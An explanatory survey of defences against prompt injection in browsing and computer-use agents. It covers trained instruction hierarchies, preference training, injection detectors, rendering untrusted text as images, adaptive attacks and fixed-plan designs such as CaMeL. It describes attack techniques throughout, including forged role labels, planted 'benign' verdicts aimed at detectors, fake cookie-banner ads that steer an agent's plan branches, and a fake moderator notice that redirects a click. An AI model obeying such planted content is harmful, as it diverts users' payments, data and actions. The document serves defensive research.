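A developer can train the model to observe the boundary instead of explaining it in every prompt. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's version, which ranks the developer's system message highest, the user's messages next, and tool output, including web pages, lowest. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore it otherwise.

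For lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked text. To cover web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections that confused the first one, put the injections into search results, and trained the first model to answer as though the results were clean.

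The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing it with a copy that had the same training without these examples. Robustness improved by up to 63 per cent, with the largest gain in keeping the system message secret. It improved by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. General ability stayed about the same, but the model refused more harmless requests on two tests that the researchers had designed to resemble attacks.

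Wallace and colleagues say a browsing agent should follow the link text "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score" because it serves the user's request. But their training data used a cruder rule, treating every instruction found on a website as one to ignore. An agent that had fully learned this rule could not follow a setup manual. They list the problem as future work and expect their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

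A learned ranking also depends on the runtime labeling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text under a privileged label more influence, so a runtime that puts a stranger's words under the user's role makes them more dangerous than they would be without training. Attackers can also forge labels inside tool output, and experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that imitating the style of a trusted source may be enough.

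### Training on pairs of answers

*SecAlign* (2024) uses a more direct kind of training. Suppose the user asks for a recipe, the data contains the word "Omelette", and a planted sentence asks about the origins of yoga. The developer prepares two answers to this input, a recipe and a history of yoga, and trains the model to prefer the recipe. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

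−log σ(β(*r*₊ − *r*₋)),

where *r*₊ is the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes the good answer than the original model did, and *r*₋ is the same quantity for the bad answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the yoga answer to the recipe.

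Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that the SecAlign training recipe damaged larger models. They applied it to Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B and tested the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools for tasks such as banking and travel. The trained model completed 6 per cent of the harmless tasks, compared with 60 per cent for the original. SecAlign had always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, and the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is often the user's request, so the model returned an empty answer.

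The researchers corrected this by placing about half of the planted sentences at the beginning and using the original model's own answers as training targets. The new version completed 84.5 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo tasks, more than the untrained model. The researchers can't fully explain this gain, which did not appear in the other models they tried. The success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 14.7 to 1.9 per cent. On WASP, the share of attacks that the agent began to carry out fell from 20.2 to 1.2 per cent, and the share it completed fell from 2.4 per cent to zero. The defence adds no computation when the model runs.

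The trained model could still work with commands as text. When asked to rephrase imperative sentences without carrying them out, it succeeded in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for the original model. An agent needs this ability to use content as information. For example, it may need to tell Mira that a document contains a suspicious instruction.

The method has limits that matter for computer use. It assumes that the runtime knows which text is untrusted, it was tested with injections in only one message of a conversation, and its training data contained no images. Chen and colleagues report that a newer image-based attack worked against a vision model trained with their recipe.

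### Detectors that read the page separately

A detector is a separate program, usually a small model, that checks each page for injections. A developer can update it without retraining the agent. Detection is difficult because ordinary pages are full of instructions, such as button labels and help texts, and the detector has to tell these from instructions meant to divert an agent.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team that includes researchers at the AI search company Perplexity, assembles 38,675 pairs of pages for this purpose. It extends an earlier collection called BrowseSafe. The two pages in each pair are identical except that only one contains an injection, so a detector trained on them can't succeed by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain topics or layouts. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a page that a deployed browser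 agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The team also added categories for attacks it often found on real sites, including fake policy updates like the hidden line in Mira's PDF.

One study compared a trained detector with 0.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, with large models prompted to look for injections. On HTML pages, the small detector classified 98.3 per cent correctly and raised false alarms on 1.35 per cent of harmless pages. That false alarm rate rose to 7.4 per cent when it read the same pages as simplified text. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the prompted models, raised false alarms on 14 to 15 per cent of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on only 4 to 5 per cent but missed more attacks. Checking 1,000 pages cost about 18 cents with the small detector and between 19 and 181 dollars with the leading large models.

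Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify a page containing an injection and, separately, to carry out a user's task on it. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed the injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack. A model that recognises an injection when asked can still follow it during a task, so a good detection score does not show that the model is safe as an agent.

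*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares a lead author with VPI-Bench, presents a detector that reads both the HTML and the screenshot, so it can catch an instruction that appears in only one of them. Its dataset has 177,585 samples, about half of them malicious, from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms. On pages from sites outside the training data, the smaller of its two models caught 99.6 per cent of attacks. When run alongside an agent on the WebArena benchmark, the detector raised a false alarm on 0.26 per cent of steps and lowered the agent's performance by 0.37 per cent. It does not slow the agent down, because it runs in parallel with the agent and is faster.

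The same tests show that a detector can do badly on attacks it wasn't designed for. The original BrowseSafe detector caught 19 per cent of the attacks in WARD's test set, with no false alarms, and none of the attacks in VPI-Bench, because it reads only text and many of these attacks were visible only in the screenshot.

A detector is also a model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can target it too, for instance by planting a verdict of "benign" for it to copy. Without special training, WARD's smaller model caught only 35 per cent of attacks on one benchmark when the HTML contained such a message. After training on 10,500 such malicious examples, it caught all of the attacks, even when the wording of the message had not appeared in the training data.

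SnapGuard checks screenshots without using a large model. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that malicious images often have unusually smooth areas, where brightness varies less from one pixel to the next than on a normal page, so the program measures this variation. It then runs text recognition on the screenshot twice, once as it is and once with the near-white areas inverted to bring out pale text on a white background. Finally, it searches the recovered text for phrases that tell a reader to click, enter a password or override a task.

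On 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images, SnapGuard detected 66 per cent of attacks overall and raised false alarms on 9 per cent of harmless images. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same task, detected 55 per cent and raised no false alarms, but took 14.5 seconds per image compared with SnapGuard's 1.8. SnapGuard caught about 80 per cent of the VPI-Bench attacks but only 13 per cent of a set of attacks on whole screenshots from a shopping and forum benchmark. Du and colleagues tested its robustness by adding random noise to the images, but an attacker who knew its rules could do more, such as avoid the listed phrases or add texture to a smooth area.

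### Turning untrusted text into a picture

A defence from September 2026 relies on the fact that models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text, while images mostly appear in training as things to describe. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, therefore suspected that a model would be less likely to obey a sentence shown as an image than the same sentence given as text. They gave six models two incompatible instructions at once, one as text and one as an image, such as to reply with "HELLO" and to reply with "GOODBYE". Every model could follow both text and image instructions when given only one. When the two conflicted, the models followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the image.

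The Pictionary defence turns every document and tool result into an image of black text on white before the model receives it, while the user's request and the developer's instructions remain text. Current models read printed text in images well, so the model can still read the content, but content that arrives as an image carries less authority than text. An attacker who controls only the words in a document or tool result cannot make them reach the model as text.

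The researchers tested ten models against seven fixed attack templates. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 29 to 8 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini and from 83 to 42 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then used two automated attackers that revised their text after each failure, and paid seven experts about 20,000 dollars for 144 hours of manual attacks. They replayed all the attacks that anyone had found against six models on banking tasks. The attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 98 per cent of cases with plain text and 10 per cent with images. The rate fell only from 19 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.5, which already resisted well, and was still 98 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

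The drop in performance depends on the task. On a customer-service benchmark, three models completed almost as many tasks as before. On a programming benchmark, two of the three lost 9 and 10 percentage points, because an edit must match the existing code exactly and one misread character makes it fail. Images also use more tokens than the text they replace, although the total cost at most doubled in the researchers' measurements.

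The defence's main limit for computer-use agents is that it does not protect against attacks that are already images, which Zhang and colleagues state are outside its scope. An agent that works from screenshots already receives untrusted text as pixels, so there is nothing to convert. Rendering text as images could still help with the agent's text inputs, such as file contents or the text of a page.

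Models' tendency to give less authority to instructions in images may also fade. After the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions shown as images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They expect training a model to operate graphical interfaces to narrow the gap between image and text attacks in the same way. In RedTeamCUA, attacks on agents worked better through screenshots than through accessibility trees, which is another reason not to assume that computer-use agents give pictures less authority.

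### What happens when the attacker adapts

Most of the low figures above come from attacks that the researchers fixed in advance. A real attacker can watch a defence work, change the text and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this to twelve published defences, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. Their success rates were above 90 per cent against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently strong adaptive attacker gets around essentially all defences that act on the prompt, the model or the input, and they designed their own tests accordingly.

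The newer studies show the same gap within a single set of results. Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign with an attack called GCG, which uses access to a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. On AlpacaFarm, a set of simple instruction tasks, ordinary attacks worked on the trained 70B model in 0.5 per cent of cases and GCG worked in 47 per cent. Most attackers can't inspect a commercial model this way, but anyone can inspect this one because Meta published its weights.

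BrowseSafe++ let an automated attacker revise real injections up to 64 times per task, using feedback on why the previous version failed. The rates given here are for models without a detector screening their input.

| Defence or model | Test | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, 70B | AlpacaFarm | 0.5% | 47.1% |
| Text as images, GPT-5.4 mini | DirectInject (documents supplied by the user) | 0.0% | 17.8% |
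| WARD detector | WARD's own test set | 0.3–0.4% | 3.1–5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no added defence | BrowseSafe++ | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5, no added defence | BrowseSafe++ | 0.5% | 65.2% |

WARD's figures count attacks that got past the detector, while the others count attacks that worked on the model. WARD looks strongest here, but its adaptive attacker was the same program used in its training, with ten attempts per sample instead of five. Results from PIArena, an outside framework, are somewhat reassuring. Its adaptive attacks succeeded in about 3 per cent of cases against WARD, 46 per cent against the detector DataSentinel and 92 per cent against two others. But those attacks targeted text tasks such as summarising, not web agents.

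In the BrowseSafe++ tests, attacks that only had to distort the agent's answer worked on Claude Sonnet 5 in 41 per cent of tasks and on GPT-5.5 in 81 per cent. Attacks that had to make the agent change something, for example by sending a message or altering a file, worked in 8 and 29 per cent of tasks respectively. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but in 28 per cent of tasks the attacks worked on all seven models tested, so models often share weaknesses.

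These results also help readers interpret the attack rates in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The attack rate for GPT-5.5 is half a per cent with one fixed attempt per task and more than a hundred times higher with 64 revised attempts. A developer's rate is informative only if the card states how many attempts the testers allowed, whether they could revise the attack, and whether the product's filters were on.

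### One per cent over a hundred attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one does not affect the chance of another. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

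Real attempts are rarely independent. If the attacker posts the same sentence again and the agent reads it in the same situation, the second result will probably match the first. In the extreme case, if the attack always works on 1 per cent of tasks and never on the others, 100 attempts on one task are no more likely to produce a success than a single attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the overall chance of success, because later attempts are better than earlier ones.

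The BrowseSafe++ results show both effects. GPT-5.5 followed the original injections in 0.49 per cent of tasks. At that rate, at least one of 64 independent attempts would succeed in about 27 per cent of tasks, but the revised attacks succeeded in 65 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the original injections more often, in 2.05 per cent of tasks. The same calculation gives 73 per cent, but the revised attacks succeeded in only 31 per cent, probably because Sonnet 5 was easy to attack on some tasks and hardly any revision helped on many others. GPT-5.5's lower starting rate therefore made it look safer than Sonnet 5, although it was more vulnerable to the revised attacks.

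The expected number of victims doesn't depend on whether the agents' failures are independent. If 10,000 agents read a forum post and each has a 1 per cent chance of obeying instructions in it, the attacker can expect about 100 successes. The attacker benefits from that total, even though a person who runs one agent may find a 1 per cent risk tolerable.

### Why most alarms are false

The second calculation concerns detectors. Suppose that a detector catches 99 per cent of hostile pages, raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that 1 page in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million pages, the result is:

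| | Hostile pages | Harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, about 1 per cent, because harmless pages are so much more common than attacks that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 1 harmless page in 10,000. The small BrowseSafe++ detector's false alarm rate on HTML is 1.35 per cent, more than a hundred times higher.

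The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for the web. The rate varies greatly, since an inbox that anyone can write to is riskier than a company's internal site. The construction of BrowseSafe++ gives some evidence of how often flags are wrong in practice. The deployed agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added pages that matched suspicious patterns, removed duplicates, and had three large models vote on each of the roughly 1.1 million that remained. Only 58,036 pages received enough votes to count as real injections. Even if all of these came from the classifier's flags, about nine in ten flags were not confirmed, although the voting models also make mistakes.

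False alarms also accumulate within a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless pages and the detector has an independent 1.35 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, about one task in four will contain a false alarm. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of around 14 per cent, about 19 tasks in 20 would contain one.

The right response to an alarm depends on these numbers. If every alarm asks Mira to decide, she will see about a hundred false ones for each real one and soon approve them without reading. If every alarm stops the task, the agent becomes useless on ordinary sites. It is more practical for the runtime to let the agent keep reading but block consequential actions until the page is out of its history. A false alarm then causes some delay, while a correct one still prevents the damage. WARD's much lower false-alarm rate, 0.26 per cent of steps, would make alarms less disruptive if it holds outside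 the benchmark.

### The case for several imperfect layers

Developers of these defences do not claim to have solved the problem. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Chen and colleagues, several of them at Meta, write after discussing Meta-SecAlign's weaknesses that prompt injection "is not solved". *SecAlign* states that its method is not a standalone solution. In practice, developers combine defences that each fail sometimes, in the hope that they seldom fail together.

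Adding a detector to a trained model can stop more attacks, but the gain may be far smaller than multiplying their error rates suggests. If the model obeys 2 per cent of injections, the detector misses 5 per cent, and the two fail independently, only 0.1 per cent of attacks get past both. In the BrowseSafe++ comparison, the models had flagged 74 per cent of the pages whose injections they followed, so a separate check by the same model would have caught about three-quarters of those failures. Checking several views of a page can also catch more attacks. One open model caught 74 per cent of attacks from its best single text view and 88 per cent when an alarm on any of three views counted, although alarms on harmless pages add up in the same way.

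An attacker can also target training and filters together, by looking for text that persuades the agent without alerting the detector. Task-aligned injections, which present themselves as help with the user's request, are an obvious candidate. Still, a second layer makes the search harder, and a detector can expose it. If the operator blocks an account or a site after several alarms, the attacker gets fewer of the attempts that the calculation for 100 tries depends on. An attacker who sends one injection in one e-mail has a much smaller chance of success than one whose program can revise its text 64 times against the same agent.

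The acceptable failure rate depends on what the agent can do. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed without eliminating any class of attack, and that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to e-mail, banking or company software. This is persuasive for an agent that makes payments, which may be impossible to reverse, but much less so for one that compares train times without being logged in. Lower rates are useful in both cases, but payments also need other protection.

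None of these layers addresses false statements, which need not contain instructions. If the supplier's portal shows Mira's agent a forged total, there is no instruction for even a perfectly trained model to ignore or a perfect injection detector to flag.

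## What happens when the whole plan is written before the page is seen?

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but the model that chooses the next action still reads the page. In other designs, a model writes the whole plan from the user's request before the agent opens any page, so a page cannot add an action to the plan, however persuasive its text is. But an agent working through a screen usually has to look before it can decide where to click. Researchers have found ways to plan around this, though the resulting agents are less capable, and an attacker who cannot rewrite a plan can still misuse it.

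### A planner and a quarantined reader

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the basic pattern in April 2023. It uses two models. The planner receives the user's request and can propose actions, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content but cannot use tools. When the quarantined model extracts something from a page, ordinary code stores it in a variable, and the planner refers to the variable by name without receiving its value.

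For Mira's invoice, the planner might write this program:

1. Download the March invoice from the portal and call it `invoice`.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the total in `invoice`, as a number, and call it `total`.
3. If `total` equals 2,480, propose paying that amount to the account on file. Otherwise, stop and tell Mira.

The quarantined model will read the hidden line about small payments needing no confirmation and may treat it as true. But the program accepts only a number from that model, so the line cannot reach the planner or remove a step from the plan.

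Suppose the planner had written "pay the account named in `invoice`". A forger who changed the account number in the PDF would receive the money, even though the agent followed the plan exactly. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds formal verification to the CaMeL system, explains that Willison's pattern protects the order of actions and that CaMeL also protects the values used in them.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The interpreter gives every value a capability that records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short function written in advance checks the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call. Such a function could block a payment to a recipient taken from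 a downloaded PDF, or an e-mail sending a confidential document to an address not among its permitted readers.

People have to write these functions by hand, because there is no automatic method for deriving them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, add that most users cannot judge which permissions are risky and that users differ in what they want to share. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python, because features such as exceptions, which can redirect a program when something unexpected happens, make a plan hard to analyse before it runs. It recommends a small language designed for security instead.

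### What a fixed plan guarantees

The main guarantee of these designs is control-flow integrity: the planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Let π be the program that the planner writes from the request *R* and the list of available tools *T*:

π = Planner(*R*, *T*).

The planner does not take the content *c* as input. Whatever *c* contains, the actions taken when π runs must follow one of the paths already in π. Whoever writes *c* may influence which path π takes but cannot add a new one.

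This guarantee is weaker than the rule that content may inform a proposal but not grant authority. Under that rule, paying the account on file and paying a forger's account are different actions, but under control-flow integrity alone, the same line of the program can do either. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the program's conditions are based on true information. If the quarantined model misreads a total of 24,800 euros as 2,480, Mira's program goes on to propose a payment. The guarantee doesn't make a summary of product reviews accurate either.

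Some requests cannot be planned in advance. An agent cannot list the steps for "do what my boss asks in today's e-mail" before reading the e-mail, or the steps for setting up an unfamiliar program according to its manual before reading the manual. The rule allows an agent to follow a manual within the actions the user permitted, so a fixed plan is stricter than the rule in such cases.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., Microsoft, 2025) presents Fides, a system that calls the planner before every step. Fides shows the planner its earlier actions but replaces untrusted results with variable names. The planner can therefore revise its plan after a trusted result, which a CaMeL planner cannot do once it has written its program.

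Hiding the results creates a different problem for a Fides planner, which has to choose the next step itself and cannot base that choice on a value it does not see. A CaMeL interpreter can test a hidden yes-or-no value and take the matching branch, because the planner has already written both branches.

### Why clicks are harder to plan than e-mails

Both systems were designed for agents whose tools have a fixed meaning. A call such as `send_email(to, subject, body)` always sends an e-mail, and the interpreter can check the recipient. But `click(512, 742)` might log the user in, delete a message or submit a payment, depending on what is on the screen, so checking the coordinates does not show what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's permission checks when they adapted it to computer use, so their results show what separating the planner from the reader achieves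 without those checks.

The planner also cannot predict what state the computer will be in. The browser may be closed, a cookie banner may cover the page, or an earlier click may have missed its button. There are too many combinations to list.

One task in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications, asks the agent to "browse the natural products database" and starts on the website drugs.com. The site has no obvious button for this, so the agent has to open the page on drugs and medications and find "Natural Products" under the categories. Planners that could not see the site tended to leave it and search the web for other databases they had learned about in training.

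### Observe, verify, act

Foerster and colleagues start from the observation that the states an agent is likely to meet at any given step are predictable, even though the full set of states has no practical limit. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, instructs the planner to write a fallback for each likely state and to organise the plan around three operations:

1. **Observe.** The quarantined model describes the current screenshot, or a tool returns text from the page's controls.
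2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares this description with a prediction that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch.
3. **Act.** The planner has described the element it wants in words, such as "the site's own search box". The quarantined model returns its coordinates, and the interpreter clicks there. The plan then checks whether the screen changed.

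If the user wants this month's weather forecast for Manchester, the plan first checks whether a browser is open, then whether it shows a weather site, and each answer leads to different actions. When the quarantined model cannot find an element, the plan tries other descriptions of it. The planner's instructions also include standard routines for cookie banners and failed clicks, so it does not have to write them for every task.

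The resulting programs are much longer than those CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, where the agent uses named tools:

| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on OSWorld, unoptimised | CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

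About half of a CaMeL-NOVA plan consists of fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt. On AgentDojo, the planner can foresee the cases, so most branches depend only on values inside the program, such as a loop counter. On OSWorld, most branches depend on a model's description of the screen.

### How much ability remains

Foerster and colleagues first tested the design on 60 OSWorld tasks that UI-TARS, a small open model for computer use, had solved without a defence. UI-TARS served as the quarantined model. Within three tries, CaMeL-NOVA solved 35 of the tasks and the unoptimised version solved 11. The unoptimised version mostly completed short tasks, such as changing a font size, because a single unexpected screen could make the plan fail.

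The researchers developed the three-step method by studying successful plans on OSWorld, and the planner's instructions contain much other advice about navigating applications, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 13 per cent for this design on WebArena's websites, compared with 55 per cent for an undefended agent.

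| Agent with CaMeL-NOVA | Tasks | Solved in one try | Within three tries | Within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 60 that it had solved undefended | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 that it had solved undefended | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| UI-TARS | All 339 that OSWorld can score automatically | 15.0% | 22.7% | not tested |

The paper claims that the design retains up to 57 per cent of frontier models' performance. That figure is the success rate within five tries on the 109 tasks that the undefended Claude agent had already solved. In a single try, the protected agent solved 31 of them, or 28.4 per cent. The undefended agent was limited to 15 steps per task and solved 38 per cent of OSWorld tasks, compared with a published 58 per cent at 50 steps.

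Success within five tries also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is why Foerster and colleagues call it an upper bound. An agent looking up a fact could run five plans in parallel and compare the answers, but if Mira's agent tried five times to pay an invoice, it might pay more than once.

The claim that the design improves small models by up to 19 per cent needs the same care, because the models got three tries with the defence and only one without it. With one try each, UI-TARS solved 51 of the 339 tasks under CaMeL-NOVA and 60 without it, so the defence made the agent somewhat worse.

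The planner affected the results more than the quarantined model, which reads the screen. With UI-TARS, OpenCUA or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the quarantined model, the system solved between 65 and 68 per cent of the 60 tasks within five tries. But when the researchers compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the weakest planners solved 4. Newer planners might therefore improve the results considerably, although 17 tasks are too few to estimate by how much.

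Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, letting its planner see yes-or-no answers about the screen so that it could choose between branches. A planner that can ask unlimited questions could reconstruct the whole page from the answers, so they capped each run at 70 function calls. If each call reveals one yes or no, the planner receives at most 70 bits, equivalent to about nine characters of text. An attacker could hardly fit a written instruction into that, but false answers could still steer the planner.

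The adapted Fides solved 33 per cent of the 60 tasks in one try and 67 per cent within five, close to CaMeL-NOVA's results. But it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL-NOVA, because the planner rereads the whole history before every step.

### Steering a plan through its own branches

The fallbacks that keep a fixed plan working also give an attacker more branches to exploit. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, false content makes the quarantined model give a wrong answer, and the interpreter then takes a branch that the planner wrote for a legitimate purpose but that the attacker prefers.

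Their main example uses cookie banners. Websites in many countries show them, so a typical browsing plan contains a routine that checks whether one is visible, finds the button and clicks it. An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. The quarantined model identifies the ad as a banner, the plan runs its cookie routine, and the click opens the attacker's website.

Advertising hosts often check where an advertisement leads. The researchers avoided this check by using a harmless intermediate site that did not check its own advertisements. One fake banner took the agent to that site, and a second took it to the attacker's page. This works only if the plan allows for closing at least two banners.

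The researchers tested two checks on the quarantined model's answer. In DOM Consistency, another model examines the page's element tree to see whether the proposed click fits the instruction. This can expose a simple image advertisement, because the tree labels its frame as an advertisement. But when an advertisement contains its own HTML, the attacker can write a cookie frame into the part of the tree that the checker reads. In Multi-Modal Consensus, a model from another company also looks at the screenshot. It had difficulty telling fake banners from genuine ones, which can look much alike.

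DOM Consistency flagged six of ten attacks that used simple image advertisements, and Multi-Modal Consensus flagged five of ten that used HTML. DOM Consistency also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and Multi-Modal Consensus on 3, nearly always because they mistook a real cookie banner for a fake. Stricter settings would have caught more attacks but also stopped more ordinary browsing.

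A second attack used a banner of computed pixels at the top of a page on drugs.com. It made UI-TARS click on a particular drug instead of the natural products database and generate the explanation that the drug was a natural product. The attack got past both checks, even when they were set to tolerate many false alarms, because the page, the screenshot and the model's explanation all seemed consistent. To compute the pixels, the researchers needed access to the internal calculations of UI-TARS, which is an open model.

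Both checks have the same weakness as injection detectors, because they rely on models that examine material the attacker can influence. Adding a second model helps less when the attacker can influence what every model examines.

Control-flow integrity still limits the damage. An attacker can send an agent to a malicious website by corrupting only one common routine. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that already reads something private and sends something out, and has to corrupt both steps. To divert a payment, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, and has to deceive the agent in at least two consistent ways, for example about the recipient field and the confirm button. Few everyday plans meet these conditions, but Mira's would if her agent made the payment by clicking through the bank's website.

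### Moving the click without changing the plan

Choudhary and colleagues attacked CaMeL-NOVA without changing the branch. In their WebArena task, the agent has to upvote a particular post on Postmill, a forum similar to Reddit. The planner, GPT-5, wrote a program that requests the location of that post's upvote button and clicks there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 located the button in the screenshot.

The researchers planted a fake moderator notice in the forum's content, which led Claude to return the position of the downvote button on a different post. The program received valid coordinates, followed the branch it would have followed anyway and clicked, downvoting a post that the user never mentioned. The attack succeeded in 4 of 5 runs.

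Five runs of one task are too few to give a reliable success rate, but one successful attack shows that control-flow integrity does not guarantee that the agent does what its plan describes. The plan still specified an upvote, and a log of the program would list the expected steps in the expected order, so the downvote would appear only in the application's own record.

Choudhary and colleagues compare this to a software attack in which the attacker overwrites the stored address of the function a program will call next. The instruction to call the function stays the same but runs something else. In a computer-use agent, the coordinates play the role of the address. They are produced by grounding, which translates a description of a target into a place on the screen. This step is exposed to attack whenever the model doing it sees untrusted content. Their own system writes a small program for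 each action and hides untrusted parts of the screen from the model that locates the target.

### Planning over typed website interfaces

Another way to protect grounding is to have a programmer handle it in advance. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, argue that web agents should plan with typed interfaces instead of clicks. A typed interface is a list of functions, such as `search_products(query)` or `add_to_cart(item)`, each with fixed input and output types and a documented effect. Trusted code carries out each function by contacting the website's server or operating the page through a script. Before the task starts, the planner therefore has a description of what every action does, and no model has to find a button during the task.

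The interface alone does not stop prompt injection. If an agent chooses its next step after reading the results of `get_reviews`, and it also has `add_to_cart`, it can still follow a review that tells it to buy something. Piet and colleagues therefore require the planner to finish its program before it receives any results. A quarantined model may still classify or extract text during the run, and an attacker can mislead that model into, for example, choosing a counterfeit watch. They call this outcome manipulation and accept that their design does not prevent it.

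To estimate how many tasks fit the design, six annotators assessed whether a program for each of WebArena's 860 tasks could be written in advance, given a complete interface. In their judgement, 699 tasks (81 per cent) needed no model during execution, and the other 161 needed a quarantined model to interpret text, for example to recognise a negative review. They judged that no task needed a new plan after the model had read the content.

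The annotators ran no agent, and for every count they assumed interfaces that mostly do not exist. Benchmark tasks tend to be better specified than ordinary requests. WebArena contains nothing like "complete the action items in my e-mail", which Piet and colleagues give as an example of a task the design cannot handle. Their result is good evidence that many web tasks have a predictable structure, but it does not show that a fixed plan would suit every user.

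A Berkeley team with some of the same members has since built such an agent, called Baya. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Baya on 581 corrected WebArena tasks. They compared it with agents that choose one step at a time, one of which received the same interfaces and instructions. They tested security with 84 attacks from the WASP benchmark.

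| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks begun | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| Step by step, browser and interfaces | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

The zero result is expected from the design because the planner never receives the planted text, so the test mainly confirms that the implementation has no obvious leak. WASP's attacks are meant to make an agent perform new actions, and the study did not test outcome manipulation. Most of Baya's programs were not exposed to outcome manipulation through a model, since only 11 of 627 called one while running and the rest processed website content entirely with ordinary code.

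The higher completion rate is more surprising, because restrictions usually make agents less capable. Chow and colleagues suggest that models find it easier to write one program that uses a few relevant functions than to make a long series of choices between functions and clicks. The advantage over the stronger of the two step-by-step agents was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some tasks are also simpler to do on the page. Reordering a product takes one click on "Reorder", while Baya's program had to find the old order, create a cart, add the item and supply the delivery details.

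### Who keeps the interfaces working?

The researchers built Baya's interfaces by hand for four websites, and the time and cost figures exclude this work. Postmill offers only 16 functions to outside programs, enough for a third of its WebArena tasks. GitLab offers more than a thousand, yet some actions are possible only on the page. The team filled such gaps with scripts that operate the website, and someone has to repair a script when a redesign moves the elements it uses. Documentation can also be wrong, as with one shop's interface, which lists size and colour as optional although clothing orders fail without them.

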